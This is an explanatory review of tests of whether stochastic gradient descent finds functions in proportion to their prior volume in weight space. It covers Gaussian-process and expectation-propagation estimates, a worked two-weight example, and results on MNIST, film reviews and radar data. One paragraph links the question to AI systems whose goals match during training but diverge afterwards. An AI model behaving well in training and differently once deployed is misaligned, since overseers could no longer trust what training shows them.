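# Tests of whether stochastic gradient descent samples functions in proportion to their prior volume

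## The question and the probabilities being compared

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and uses an optimiser, usually some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly computes the network's error on a small batch of examples and shifts each weight slightly to lower it. Networks often have far more weights than training examples (overparameterisation), so many different weight settings can fit the examples perfectly but give different outputs on other inputs. One hypothesis is that SGD finds each function that fits the examples about as often as one would by drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that fit. If that is right, networks work on new data mostly because of how weights translate into behaviour, and the optimiser's contribution is secondary.

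### Why fitting the data explains so little

The puzzle behind the hypothesis took its present form in 2016, when Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then trained the same networks on a copy with random labels (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*). The networks fitted the random labels with the same optimiser settings and only a modest increase in training time. One of them, a small Inception network with 1,649,402 weights, reached 100% accuracy on the training images in both cases. On test images it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, where guessing gives 10%. These runs used no explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, to discourage overfitting. Adding such a penalty and randomly cropping the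 training images raised the 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain but a small one compared with the gap between 85.75% and chance.

Classical learning theory guarantees good performance on new data when the learner can return only a limited range of functions. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that SGD does not limit a network to such a range, because a learner limited in that way would have failed to fit the random labels. Something must therefore favour some of the functions that fit the data over others. Sterkenburg and colleagues reserve the term inductive bias for this preference and distinguish it from regularisation, which accepts a worse fit in return for lower complexity.

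A very large number of functions can fit the same training data equally well. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n inputs with d features each. If the n inputs include the test images, some weight settings therefore get every training image right and every test image wrong. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the scale with a two-class task and 100 test inputs. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, ways to label the test inputs, all compatible with a perfect training score. More than half of these labellings contain between 47 and 53 errors, and only about 10⁻²³ per cent contain three or fewer. A learner that chose uniformly at random among the fitting functions would, on average, do no better than guessing.

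### The optimiser or the map

The optimiser is the obvious place to look for the inductive bias, and its effect is known in simple models. Zhang and colleagues show that SGD on linear models settles on a fitting solution whose weights are small overall. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin when a straight boundary can separate the classes. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes an implicit bias of this sort as the prevailing explanation for deep networks too.

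The alternative starts from the parameter-function map, which exists before any training. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) define this map as the rule that takes each weight setting θ to the function f_θ that the network computes. Many settings lead to the same function, and some functions may occupy a much larger region of weight space than others. An optimiser with no bias of its own would still tend to end up in the larger regions. Valle Pérez and colleagues also argue that these regions belong to simple functions.

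Some early evidence against a special role for SGD came from plain gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step and so lacks SGD's randomness, yet generalises within a few percentage points of SGD. Mingard and colleagues argue that such gaps matter for tuning a network that already generalises, which they distinguish from the question of why networks generalise at all. This distinction seems fair, but it leaves open the possibility that all gradient methods share a bias. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested that possibility in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* by training networks with optimisers that use no gradients. They report that generalisation does not depend strongly on the choice of optimiser.

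The question also interests people who argue about the goals of advanced AI systems, because several different goals could produce the same good behaviour throughout training but different behaviour afterwards. If training selects among the functions that fit the training data by the share of weight space each occupies, estimates of those shares would be evidence about which goal to expect. They would be much weaker evidence if the outcome depends on the optimiser's path instead.

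### Three probabilities

These experiments define a function as the list of labels a network assigns to a fixed, finite set of inputs, made up of the training set S and a test set E. Every network compared fits S, so the functions differ only in their labels on E, and with two classes each function can be written as a string of zeros and ones. Two networks that agree on S and E count as the same function, even if they behave differently on other inputs. The definition is deliberately coarse because otherwise no function would turn up twice in a sample, and nobody could estimate how often it occurs.

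The prior volume of a function f is the probability that an untrained network expresses it:

$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{M}(\theta) = f]\, P_{\text{par}}(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the parameter-function map, $P_{\text{par}}$ is the distribution the weights are drawn from (typically a Gaussian), and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the weights θ express f and 0 otherwise. The integral is the volume of the region of weight space that expresses f, with each part weighted by how likely a random draw is to land there.

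The Bayesian posterior follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P_B(f|S) = \frac{P(S|f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}, \qquad P(S) = \sum_{g \in C(S)} P(g)$$

Mingard and colleagues use a 0-1 likelihood: P(S|f) is 1 if f matches every training label and 0 if it misses any. C(S) is the set of functions that match them all. For two functions f and g in that set, the likelihood is 1 in both cases and P(S) is the same number, so

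$$\frac{P_B(f|S)}{P_B(g|S)} = \frac{P(f)}{P(g)}$$

The posterior excludes functions that do not fit the training data and ranks the rest as the prior does. One could sample from it without an optimiser by drawing random weights and discarding every draw that gets a training label wrong.

The optimiser probability describes what training does instead:

$$P_{\text{SGD}}(f|S) = \int q(f \mid \theta_0, S)\; p_0(\theta_0)\; d\theta_0$$

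The starting weights θ₀ come from an initialisation distribution $p_0$, which may differ from $P_{\text{par}}$. The factor q is the probability that SGD, started at θ₀ and trained on S, finishes at weights that express f, and the integral averages q over all possible starts. Mingard and colleagues normally stop training after the first pass through the data that leaves the network with no classification errors on S. In runs they label "overtraining", they continue for a set number of further passes.

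The hypothesis is that $P_{\text{SGD}}(f|S) \approx P_B(f|S)$. In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed this informally so that they could apply a theorem bounding the test error. Mingard and colleagues then measured both probabilities for small classifiers and reported close agreement. Agreement would mean that the untrained network already determines which of the functions that fit the training data are more likely. This alone would not explain good generalisation, because if the prior were uniform over all labellings, an SGD that matched the posterior perfectly would classify test inputs at chance.

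### The volume hypothesis, and what "volume" refers to

The volume hypothesis, which later authors credit to Chiang and colleagues, is a direct claim about generalisation. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) states that, under this hypothesis, solutions that generalise well fill a significantly larger volume of weight space than solutions that do not, so generalisation comes mainly from the architecture's bias and SGD's implicit bias is secondary. The hypothesis could be true even if SGD's probabilities for individual functions differed from the posterior's, provided that the differences were confined to functions with low test error.

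Pakman and colleagues, who test the hypothesis, doubt that it explains much, because whether a function generalises well depends on the test data, which neither the weights nor the training set determines. They prefer to treat the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias, the tendency of random networks to express functions with short descriptions, since one can define this bias without mentioning test data. This is a reasonable objection to volume as a final explanation, but it does not apply to the hypothesis as a claim about a given network and dataset, where one can measure the volumes.

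Prior volume is different from flatness, though the two are easy to confuse. Researchers call a minimum of the training loss flat when the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, and they usually measure this by the loss's second derivatives at that point. Flatness therefore describes the loss near one weight setting, whereas P(f) is the total prior probability of all weight settings that express f, and does not depend on the loss. Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that a function can have minima of very different sharpness in networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the curvature of the loss but leaves the network's function, and therefore its prior volume, the same.

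Flatness and volume may still be correlated. Wu and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that large differences in flatness reflect large differences in the volume of the surrounding basins, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) bases the link between volume and generalisation on the idea that flat minima are larger. Pakman and colleagues point out that other recent work uses "volume" to mean the size of a region with low training error, whatever its test error. A result about one of these quantities may not hold for another.

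### A unit with two weights

The definitions do not require $P_{\text{SGD}}$ to equal $P_B$, and the two differ in an example small enough to work by hand. The example is a unit with two weights and no bias term, which outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. The weights are independent draws from the same Gaussian, centred on zero. The inputs are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and each function is written as its three labels in that order. The labels then depend only on the signs of w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂.

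With both weights positive the sum is positive too, which gives 111 with probability 1/4. Both negative gives 000, also 1/4. If w₁ is positive and w₂ negative, the larger of the two in size decides the sign of the sum, and by symmetry 101 and 100 receive 1/8 each. The mirror image gives 011 and 010 another 1/8 each. No weights produce 110 or 001. (The number of 1s in the string comes out as zero, one, two or three with probability 1/4 each, in line with a theorem, which Mingard and colleagues cite, that a unit of this kind with random weights is equally likely to show any balance between the classes.)

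If the training set is one example, the input (1,0) with label 1, only the functions 111, 101 and 100 fit it. Their prior volumes add up to 1/2, and dividing each volume by that total gives posterior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

Gradient descent works on the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ before the threshold. Because this sum is linear, each update moves the weights along the training input, (1,0), so only w₁ changes and w₂ keeps its random starting value. If the steps are tiny and training stops as soon as the label is right, half of all runs start with w₁ positive, stop at once, and divide among the three functions as the posterior does. In the other half, w₁ rises from a negative value to just above zero. The result is then 111 if w₂ is positive and 100 if w₂ is negative, because a negative w₂ outweighs the tiny w₁. Over all runs, the probabilities are 1/2 for 111, 1/8 for 101 and 3/8 for 100.

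Suppose instead that training never stops and minimises the logistic loss, here log(1 + e^(−w₁)). This loss keeps falling as w₁ grows, so w₁ increases without limit and eventually exceeds the magnitude of any negative w₂. Every run that would have ended at the function 100 therefore moves on to 101.

| Function | Prior volume | Bayesian posterior | Gradient descent, stopped at zero error | Gradient descent, run indefinitely |
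|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |

The last two columns have the same prior, data and direction for every update, but their probabilities fall on opposite sides of the posterior. For the unseen input (1,1), the posterior probability of label 1 is 3/4, compared with 5/8 under early stopping and 1 under endless training. A measured match or mismatch between $P_{\text{SGD}}$ and $P_B$ therefore applies to the particular stopping rule used.

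Mingard and colleagues do not expect the two probabilities to agree for an arbitrary learner, so the table is consistent with their view. Their heuristic argument for large networks compares the volume of a function's region with the size of its basin of attraction, roughly the set of starting weights from which the optimiser reaches it. In the example, the function 100 occupies a narrow wedge of the weight plane, but under early stopping its basin also includes the whole quadrant where both weights start out negative. Distortions of that size matter when volumes differ by a factor of two. If volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, as Mingard and colleagues suppose for real networks, basin sizes should still roughly track them. The argument makes agreement plausible on a logarithmic scale, where a function still counts as a good match if training finds it three times as often as its volume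 predicts.

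## How to run the comparison

Nobody can calculate $P_{\text{SGD}}(f|S)$ or $P_B(f|S)$ exactly for a network of practical size, so a test has to estimate both and compare them function by function. Mingard and colleagues (2020; journal version 2021) trained a very large number of networks on the same data, counted how often each function appeared, and compared these frequencies with a posterior that they estimated without any training. The posterior is harder to estimate than the SGD frequencies, and each method of estimating it introduces its own error.

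### From a dataset to a string of bits

The experimenters first reduce each task to two classes, so that a network needs only one output, whose sign gives the label. They then choose a training set S and a test set E and keep both the same in every run, because the probabilities depend on both.

| Dataset | The two classes | Size of S | Size of E |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | even digits; odd digits | 10,000 | 100 |
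| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | T-shirts, coats, pullovers, shirts and bags; trousers, dresses, sandals, trainers and ankle boots | 10,000 | 100 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | positive; negative | 45,000 | 50 |
| Ionosphere (radar returns, 34 features each) | signs of structure in the ionosphere; no such signs | 301 | 50 |

E has to be small because counting works only if the same string of labels turns up many times. On MNIST, Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images are roughly independent. With independent errors, a network with a 2% chance of error on each of 100 images would produce the error-free string in 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, of runs. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured an error of 32% for a convolutional network, a type designed for images, on a two-class version of CIFAR10. At that rate, the same calculation gives the error-free string a probability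 of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Real error rates differ between images, which makes the most common string more likely than this, but counting still works far better on tasks with few errors.

For the IMDb task, the experimenters removed the most common words from the reviews and used a larger training set and a smaller test set so that functions would recur often enough to count. The protocol therefore favours tasks on which networks already generalise well. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser's bias may have a larger effect on harder tasks.

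Ignoring behaviour outside S and E can also hide disagreements. Suppose a string covers two functions that differ only on other inputs, each with a posterior probability of 5%. An optimiser that reached one in 10% of runs and never reached the other would appear to match the posterior perfectly. A different test set might separate the two functions. Mingard and colleagues repeated the MNIST comparison on a second set of 100 images and found similar results, with small differences in the probabilities. Both test sets came from the same collection as the training data, so this check does not cover unfamiliar kinds of input.

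### Counting where training ends

Every run starts from fresh random weights. In the fully connected networks, where each unit receives input from every unit in the layer before, the weights come from a Gaussian with its tails cut off and a standard deviation of 1/√w, where w is the layer's width. Biases start at zero. The main example has two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. The network then trains with SGD or with one of four variants (Adam, Adagrad, RMSprop and Adadelta) that adjust the step size for each weight. Training stops after the first epoch (a full pass through S) with no training errors, and the program records the labels the network gives to E.

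The estimate of $P_{\text{SGD}}(f|S)$ is the number of runs that end at f divided by the number of successful runs. Most experiments use between 10⁴ and 10⁶ networks.

Mingard and colleagues argue that this stopping rule most closely matches the 0-1 likelihood, which ignores how confidently a function fits the training labels. The rule also keeps the runs short. But the choice of stopping rule can change the probabilities, as the two-weight example showed, so they repeat some experiments with 64 more epochs.

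The comparison excludes any run that has not reached zero error after a maximum number of steps. The estimated probabilities then sum to one, but $P_{\text{SGD}}$ is a probability among successful runs only. If failures were common, and more common from some starting points than others, excluding them would distort the comparison.

In their earlier test, Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a small network on functions of seven binary inputs. Plain SGD did not reach zero error, so they used Adam and a modified SGD that picks training examples more often when the network has recently got them wrong. Their result therefore concerns those two methods, and the modified SGD's way of picking examples could introduce a bias of its own.

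### Untrained networks as Gaussian processes

Random weights almost never fit 10,000 labels, so Mingard and colleagues estimate the posterior using the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP), a mathematical description of very wide untrained networks.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. For any finite list of inputs, the outputs of a randomly drawn function follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. With an average output of zero, the only other thing to specify is how strongly the outputs for each pair of inputs vary together. A formula called the kernel, k(x, x′), supplies that number. For inputs x₁, …, xₙ with outputs y = (y₁, …, yₙ), the probability density is

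$$p(y) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\, y^{T} K^{-1} y\right), \qquad K_{ij} = k(x_i, x_j)$$

A wide random network behaves this way because its output is a sum of many small random contributions, one from each unit in the last hidden layer, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian. Radford Neal proved the result in 1994 for networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width, and later work extended it to deeper and convolutional networks. Researchers can compute the kernel from the architecture and the spread of the random weights and biases, without building a network.

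The labels come from the signs of the outputs. If the outputs for two inputs each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, as might be the case for two similar images, then both outputs are positive with probability 0.43, both are negative with probability 0.43, and each of the two mixed labellings has probability 0.07. These four probabilities are the prior volumes of the four possible functions on the two inputs. The same principle applies to 10,100 inputs, but no simple formula gives the probability of a particular pattern of signs.

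The NNGP is exact only for infinitely wide networks. To see how well it describes finite ones, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights 10⁷ times for a network with two hidden layers of 784 units and recorded the labels it gave to ten MNIST images. The frequencies of the labellings agreed very closely with those from the matching Gaussian process. But ten images allow only 1,024 labellings, and the check covered only the prior, with no training data. There is a separate dispute about whether the approximation is good enough at finite width for a posterior based on thousands of examples.

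The result can also depend on the spread chosen for the random weights and biases. In the seven-input test, Valle Pérez and colleagues found close agreement with trained networks when they set both spread parameters to 10, and a significantly worse correlation when they set both to 1. Mingard and colleagues base the prior on the distribution from which training starts, which leaves less room to choose a prior that happens to match. Their prior differs from that distribution only in giving the biases a small spread, typically a tenth of that of the weights, whereas the fully connected networks start with biases of zero.

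### Exact sampling with squared-error loss

The first route treats classification as regression, with targets −1 and +1 for the two classes, and trains the network to reduce the squared error. The corresponding posterior assumes that each training output equals its target plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². To imitate a network trained to low loss, Mingard and colleagues set σ² to 0.002, which keeps the outputs within a few hundredths of their targets.

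With Gaussian noise added to a Gaussian prior, the posterior for the outputs on E is also Gaussian, and standard formulas give its mean m and covariance C:

$$m = K_{ES}(K_{SS}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} y_S, \qquad C = K_{EE} - K_{ES}(K_{SS}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}K_{SE}$$

Here $K_{SS}$ holds the kernel values among training inputs, $K_{EE}$ those among test inputs, and $K_{ES}$ and $K_{SE}$ those between the two sets. The list of targets is $y_S$, and I is the identity matrix. A program draws a set of test outputs from this distribution, turns every positive value into 1 and every other value into 0, and records the resulting string. It repeats this up to 10⁷ times and counts how often each string occurs to estimate $P_B(f|S)$. Each draw takes much less compute than a training run because it doesn't use a network.

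The sampling is exact for this posterior, but this posterior differs from the one in the definition. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, suppose the first input is the training set, with label 1. If the first input's output only has to be positive, the second input also gets label 1 with probability 0.86. If its output has to be close to +1, the probability rises to 0.98. Mingard and colleagues make the related point that their method treats training and test labels differently, but say they expect the effect to be small.

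The comparison has a further mismatch because training stops once every output has the right sign, when many outputs may still be far from their targets. A close match despite this would suggest that the details of the likelihood matter little for this task, but a poor match would be harder to interpret.

### Expectation propagation for the 0-1 likelihood

Most classifiers use cross-entropy loss, which penalises a low predicted probability for the correct class and usually trains faster than squared error on these tasks. For networks trained this way, Mingard and colleagues return to the 0-1 likelihood, which makes the posterior a Gaussian cut off along thousands of boundaries, one for each training label. They approximate this posterior with an ordinary Gaussian using expectation propagation (EP), a standard method for such distributions.

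EP starts by giving each training label a Gaussian factor that approximates its sharp cut, then improves these factors one at a time. For each label, the algorithm replaces the factor with the exact cut, computes the total probability, mean and variance of the result, and chooses a new Gaussian factor that reproduces those three numbers. Changing one factor affects the calculation for all the others, so the algorithm cycles through the labels until the factors settle. The total probability under the final approximation estimates how likely a random network is to produce the whole labelling.

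The posterior probability of any function f that fits S is P(f)/P(S). EP can estimate P(f) from f's labels on S and E together, and P(S) from the labels on S alone. It can assign a probability to any chosen string of labels, including strings too rare to appear in a sample. Mingard and colleagues use it to estimate posterior probabilities for functions that make anywhere from no errors on E to an error on every input.

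The approximation is very good for a single cut. In the two-input example, replacing the cut with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance gives a probability of 0.85 that the second input has label 1, and the exact answer is 0.86. With thousands of cuts the errors can build up, and they are hard to check. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared EP with a cruder method, the Laplace approximation, on 1,000 inputs and found that the logarithms of the probabilities differed by less than about 10%. But for a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a 10% difference in the logarithm changes the probability by a factor of ten billion.

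The two papers also disagree about the direction of the error. In 2018 Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote that EP appeared to overestimate probabilities. Mingard and colleagues, who had more ways of checking it, concluded that EP underestimates them by an amount that follows an approximate power law. On logarithmic axes, the estimates lie roughly along a straight line, but its height and slope are wrong. Mingard and colleagues describe EP as reasonably good for relative probabilities and less good for absolute ones.

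To correct the height of the points, the EP estimates for each system were multiplied by a constant that made the probabilities of the functions the optimiser found add up to one. The constant was 3.59 for the fully connected network on MNIST, 97 for the ionosphere data, and 1.15 × 10⁵ for the film reviews, where the network was an LSTM, a type that reads text one word at a time. On a logarithmic plot, this correction shifts all the points by the same distance without changing their slope or scatter. The height of the points is therefore not evidence of agreement, but a tight correlation still is.

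The correction also assumes that the functions the optimiser found hold nearly all of the posterior probability. In a rough check using squared-error sampling, the functions that both methods found made up 54.1% of the posterior sample for the film reviews and 43.1% for the ionosphere data. The film-review share may be low partly because that comparison used only 2,200 trained networks. Even if both shares are accurate, the correction would be off by only about a factor of two.

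### Drawing the weights directly

For a small enough network, researchers can estimate the prior without a Gaussian process. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. It has only 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so a 128-bit string fully describes a function, and researchers don't need a test set to group functions. They drew random weights up to 10¹⁰ times and counted how often each string appeared. These frequencies estimate P(f) for the finite-width network, with only sampling error.

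Mingard and colleagues extended the method to the posterior. They chose a target function, took its labels on 32 of the 128 inputs as the training set, drew 10¹⁰ sets of weights, and kept only those that got all 32 labels right. Each surviving draw is a sample from the exact posterior under the 0-1 likelihood, and they treat the result as the gold standard for judging the other estimates. (The same procedure on small image tasks goes by the name Guess and Check.)

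They tested seven target functions in this way. For the simplest targets, EP gave probabilities close to the directly sampled ones. For more complex targets, it greatly underestimated them, and for the most complex, sampling from the EP posterior never produced the same function twice. Estimates from sampling the squared-error posterior correlated reasonably well with those from the direct method, so squared error is the more trustworthy of the two Gaussian-process methods, at least on a network this small.

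Direct sampling quickly becomes impractical because the share of draws that fit the training labels equals P(S). If random networks produced all labellings equally often, only about two in 10¹⁰ draws would fit 32 training labels. The experiment worked because random weights express the target functions fairly often. Direct sampling is therefore practical only for targets that the prior already favours, and even the most complex of the seven targets was simple compared with most of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions.

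### What a million runs can detect

There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible functions on a test set of 100 inputs, so their average posterior probability is below 10⁻³⁰. A function with probability 10⁻⁸ is far more likely than average, but its expected count in 10⁶ runs is 0.01, and it has a 99% chance of never appearing. The comparison therefore covers only the most probable functions. EP can give a posterior probability for the rest, but there is no measurement of $P_{\text{SGD}}$ to compare it with. Mingard and colleagues say that they can only conjecture that the optimiser follows the posterior across the whole range.

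Even if a function appears in the sample, its measured frequency may be unreliable. A count of ten has a statistical error of about 30%. The expected count is ten for a function with probability 10⁻⁵ in a sample of a million networks, or 10⁻³ in a sample of 10⁴. Mingard and colleagues trained 10⁴ networks with cross-entropy loss on the film reviews.

A larger test set quickly makes the problem worse. If errors on different inputs are independent, a string's probability is the product of one factor per input, so doubling the size of E roughly squares the probability. A string that comes up in one run in a thousand on 100 images would have a counterpart on 200 similar images that comes up in one run in a million. On 10,000 images, the probability would be 10⁻³⁰⁰. Mingard and colleagues suggest estimating the highest probabilities on large test sets by multiplying results from smaller ones,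 which relies on the errors remaining independent.

### Functions that only one method finds

The results are usually shown in a scatter plot of $P_B$ against $P_{\text{SGD}}$, with both axes logarithmic. Each point is a function, and functions on the diagonal have the same probability under both. A function missing from one of the samples has an estimated probability of zero there, which a logarithmic axis cannot show. Mingard and colleagues place such functions on the edge of the plot, and usually also place functions that appear fewer than ten times there.

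A point on the edge of the plot could represent a trivial or an enormous disagreement. If SGD finds a function in 50 of a million runs and a posterior sample of the same size never contains it, the point would be in the same place whether the true posterior probability is 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻²⁵.

Many points can also fall on the edges when the two methods agree exactly. If a million functions each have probability 10⁻⁸ under both methods, together they account for 1% of all outcomes, so about 10,000 of them would appear in a million training runs and about 10,000 in a million posterior samples. Only about 100 would appear in both. Nearly all of those that appeared would do so only once, which gives them an estimated probability of 10⁻⁶, a hundred times too high. Valle Pérez and colleagues typically remove functions that occur only once from their plots for this reason.

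A better measure is the total probability of the shared functions under each method, which Mingard and colleagues report for many of their squared-error comparisons. It can reveal a disagreement that you could miss by looking only at the points near the diagonal. In their test with 20% of the MNIST training labels randomised, the shared functions accounted for 99.3% of the posterior sample but only 24.3% of the training runs.

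No such figure is available for cross-entropy loss with the EP ratio. In that case the experimenters calculate posterior probabilities only for the functions that the optimiser found, so the plot would omit any function that training never reaches, even if its posterior probability is high.

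## What the direct comparisons found

Valle Pérez and colleagues made the first direct comparison in 2018, on a network with 128 possible inputs. Two years later, Mingard and colleagues extended it to image and text classifiers. Both groups found that training reaches the most common functions about as often as expected from their prior volume. These are the founding results for the hypothesis, though tests from 2024 to 2026 complicate them.

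### Seven binary inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues chose one target function and trained their small network on 118 of the 128 inputs, which left ten labels undetermined, so 1,024 functions fit each training set. They repeated this with different training sets, averaged each function's probability over them, and compared the averages for trained networks with those from the Gaussian process. The averages agreed closely, with some scatter, for both Adam and the modified SGD.

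Averaging over training sets accounts for some of that agreement. The target function fits every training set. A function that differs from it on one input fits only if that input is among the ten left out, as it is for 7.8% of randomly chosen training sets. A function that differs on two inputs fits only 0.55% of them. Both averages therefore fall steeply as the number of errors rises, whatever bias the optimiser has.

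A later experiment by Mingard and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained the same network on a fixed set of 32 inputs for each of their seven simpler target functions, and compared the results with the posterior from direct sampling of weights. The two sets of probabilities correlated and were of similar size for every target. With cross-entropy loss, SGD consistently gave the most likely functions about twice as much probability as the posterior did. This difference is small on a logarithmic scale, but they note that it can significantly affect the average test error when one function dominates. This was the cleanest of the early tests because it needed no Gaussian process, but it covers only simple targets on a very small network.

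In an appendix, Valle Pérez and colleagues discuss possible evidence that SGD sometimes departs from the posterior. It comes from a theorem about test error, and no one counted functions to obtain it. If a learner samples from the posterior given m training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its expected test error ε satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

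This limit on the error falls as the total prior volume of the fitting functions rises. For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 images of two-class MNIST, the limit was 13.4% and the measured error was 2.3%. For the same number of images from two-class CIFAR10, the limit was 48.5% and the measured error was 32.0%.

The limit depends on the assumed variance of the random weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the variance of weights after SGD training and found it was about a tenth of the value they had assumed. With the measured variance, the limit rose above 50%, even for correctly labelled data. They suggest that SGD may have a stronger bias towards good solutions than random Gaussian weights do, perhaps because it is more likely to end in flat regions. They also caution that the variance of trained weights depends on the shape of the fitting region, so it need not be the right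 variance for the prior.

The result may come from how they calculated P(S). They replaced the sharp threshold between the two labels with a smooth one, so an output near zero is almost equally likely to mean either label. Smaller weights produce smaller outputs. If all the outputs are close to zero, the calculation gives each training label a probability of about one half, and the limit comes out just above 50% for any data. I would expect exactly this pattern from the approximation alone, so the appendix is weak evidence that SGD departs from the posterior.

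### A million networks on MNIST

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained the fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on two-class MNIST. They used squared-error loss and plain SGD, with batches of 32 images and a learning rate of 0.01, and took a million samples each from SGD and the Gaussian process. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

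The two samples had 913 functions in common. These accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior sample, and each function's probabilities under the two methods were typically within a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability for both methods. With about 10³⁰ functions available, two unrelated ways of choosing among them would overlap far less.

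However, the 913 functions are not 913 separate confirmations. Mingard and colleagues found that a few difficult images cause most of the errors. Since errors on different images are nearly independent, a function's probability is roughly a product of one factor per image. Ten difficult images, each classified correctly or incorrectly, could produce 1,024 functions. If the error rates on those ten images were the same under SGD and the posterior, nearly all the points would fall close to the diagonal.

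Some of that agreement could come from difficult images. A badly drawn 4 that looks like a 9 is likely to mislead any classifier, whatever its inductive bias. Comparing SGD with an unrelated method of similar accuracy, such as a collection of decision trees, would show how much of the correlation is due to difficult images and how much to the network's prior.

About 2.3% of SGD runs, or 23,000 networks, ended at functions that never appeared in the posterior sample, while 0.04% of posterior draws were functions that SGD never reached. SGD reached all the functions with high posterior probability, but it also reached rare ones more often than expected from the posterior.

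### Clothing, film reviews and radar

Mingard and colleagues changed the architecture while keeping the data fixed on Fashion-MNIST. Their convolutional network had an average error of 2.25% when trained with Adam and cross-entropy loss. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the image, reduced this to 1.96%. The most likely function with a single error became more probable under both Adam and the estimated posterior. Difficult images cannot explain why both probabilities rose, because the images were the same. This is a single example, but it supports a causal role for the architecture better than another correlation would.

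For the network with max-pooling, trained with squared-error loss, SGD and the posterior agreed almost perfectly. Their average errors were 2.01% and 2.00%, and the same function accounted for more than 99% of the samples from each. The two methods therefore agree on the most probable function, but the other functions have too little probability to test whether both methods rank them in the same order.

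The agreement was looser on the other two tasks. One used an LSTM to classify film reviews, and the other used a fully connected network with three layers of 256 units on the radar data. The table compares both tasks with MNIST, with squared-error loss for all three.

| Task and optimiser | Error after training | Error of the posterior | Share of training runs ending at shared functions | Share of the posterior sample on shared functions |
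|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| Film reviews, Adadelta | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Ionosphere, Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |

The film-review samples were small, so many functions could be missing from one of them by chance. In the ionosphere data, nearly every function that Adam found also appeared in the posterior sample, but more than half of the posterior sample fell on functions that Adam did not find. Adam therefore seems to have concentrated on a smaller set of functions there than the posterior does, the opposite of what SGD did on MNIST.

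### The neural tangent kernel

The Gaussian process describes a very wide network before training. Jacot and colleagues introduced a related tool in 2018, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), that describes a very wide network during training. For two inputs x and x′ it adds up, over all the weights, the product of the output's sensitivities to each weight:

$$\Theta(x,x') = \sum_i \frac{\partial f_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\,\frac{\partial f_\theta(x')}{\partial \theta_i}$$

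If the sum is large, a small gradient step that changes the output for x also changes the output for x′ considerably. In the limit of infinite width and infinitely small steps, the kernel stays fixed throughout training, so we can calculate where gradient descent will end from any random start.

On MNIST, Mingard and colleagues found that the NTK calculation matched SGD less well than the posterior did, even though it includes an optimiser. The NTK's average error of 1.69% was close to the others, but its samples were heavily concentrated on a single function with two errors. Only 65.8% of SGD runs ended at functions that appeared among ten million samples from the NTK, whereas 97.70% ended at functions in the posterior sample. The NTK also produced the functions that made up 77.5% of the posterior sample.

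Mingard and colleagues call this behaviour surprising and suggest that the infinitely small learning rate may be the cause. It is a problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis, because the NTK is an idealised form of gradient descent and still departs noticeably from the posterior. Comparing average errors can miss such differences, because the NTK and the posterior differ by only 0.08 percentage points in average error but distribute their probability quite differently.

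### Optimisers, batch sizes and training-set sizes

Mingard and colleagues call the agreement with the posterior a first-order effect and the differences between training methods second-order effects. They measured the second-order effects by training the MNIST network with cross-entropy loss and varying the optimiser and batch size. The posterior stayed the same, so any change in the results must come from the training method.

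| Optimiser | Batch size | Test error when training first reaches zero error | Test error after 64 epochs at zero error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% | |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% | 1.73% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% | |
| Adam, learning rate four times higher | 512 | 2.14% | |
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% | 2.19% |
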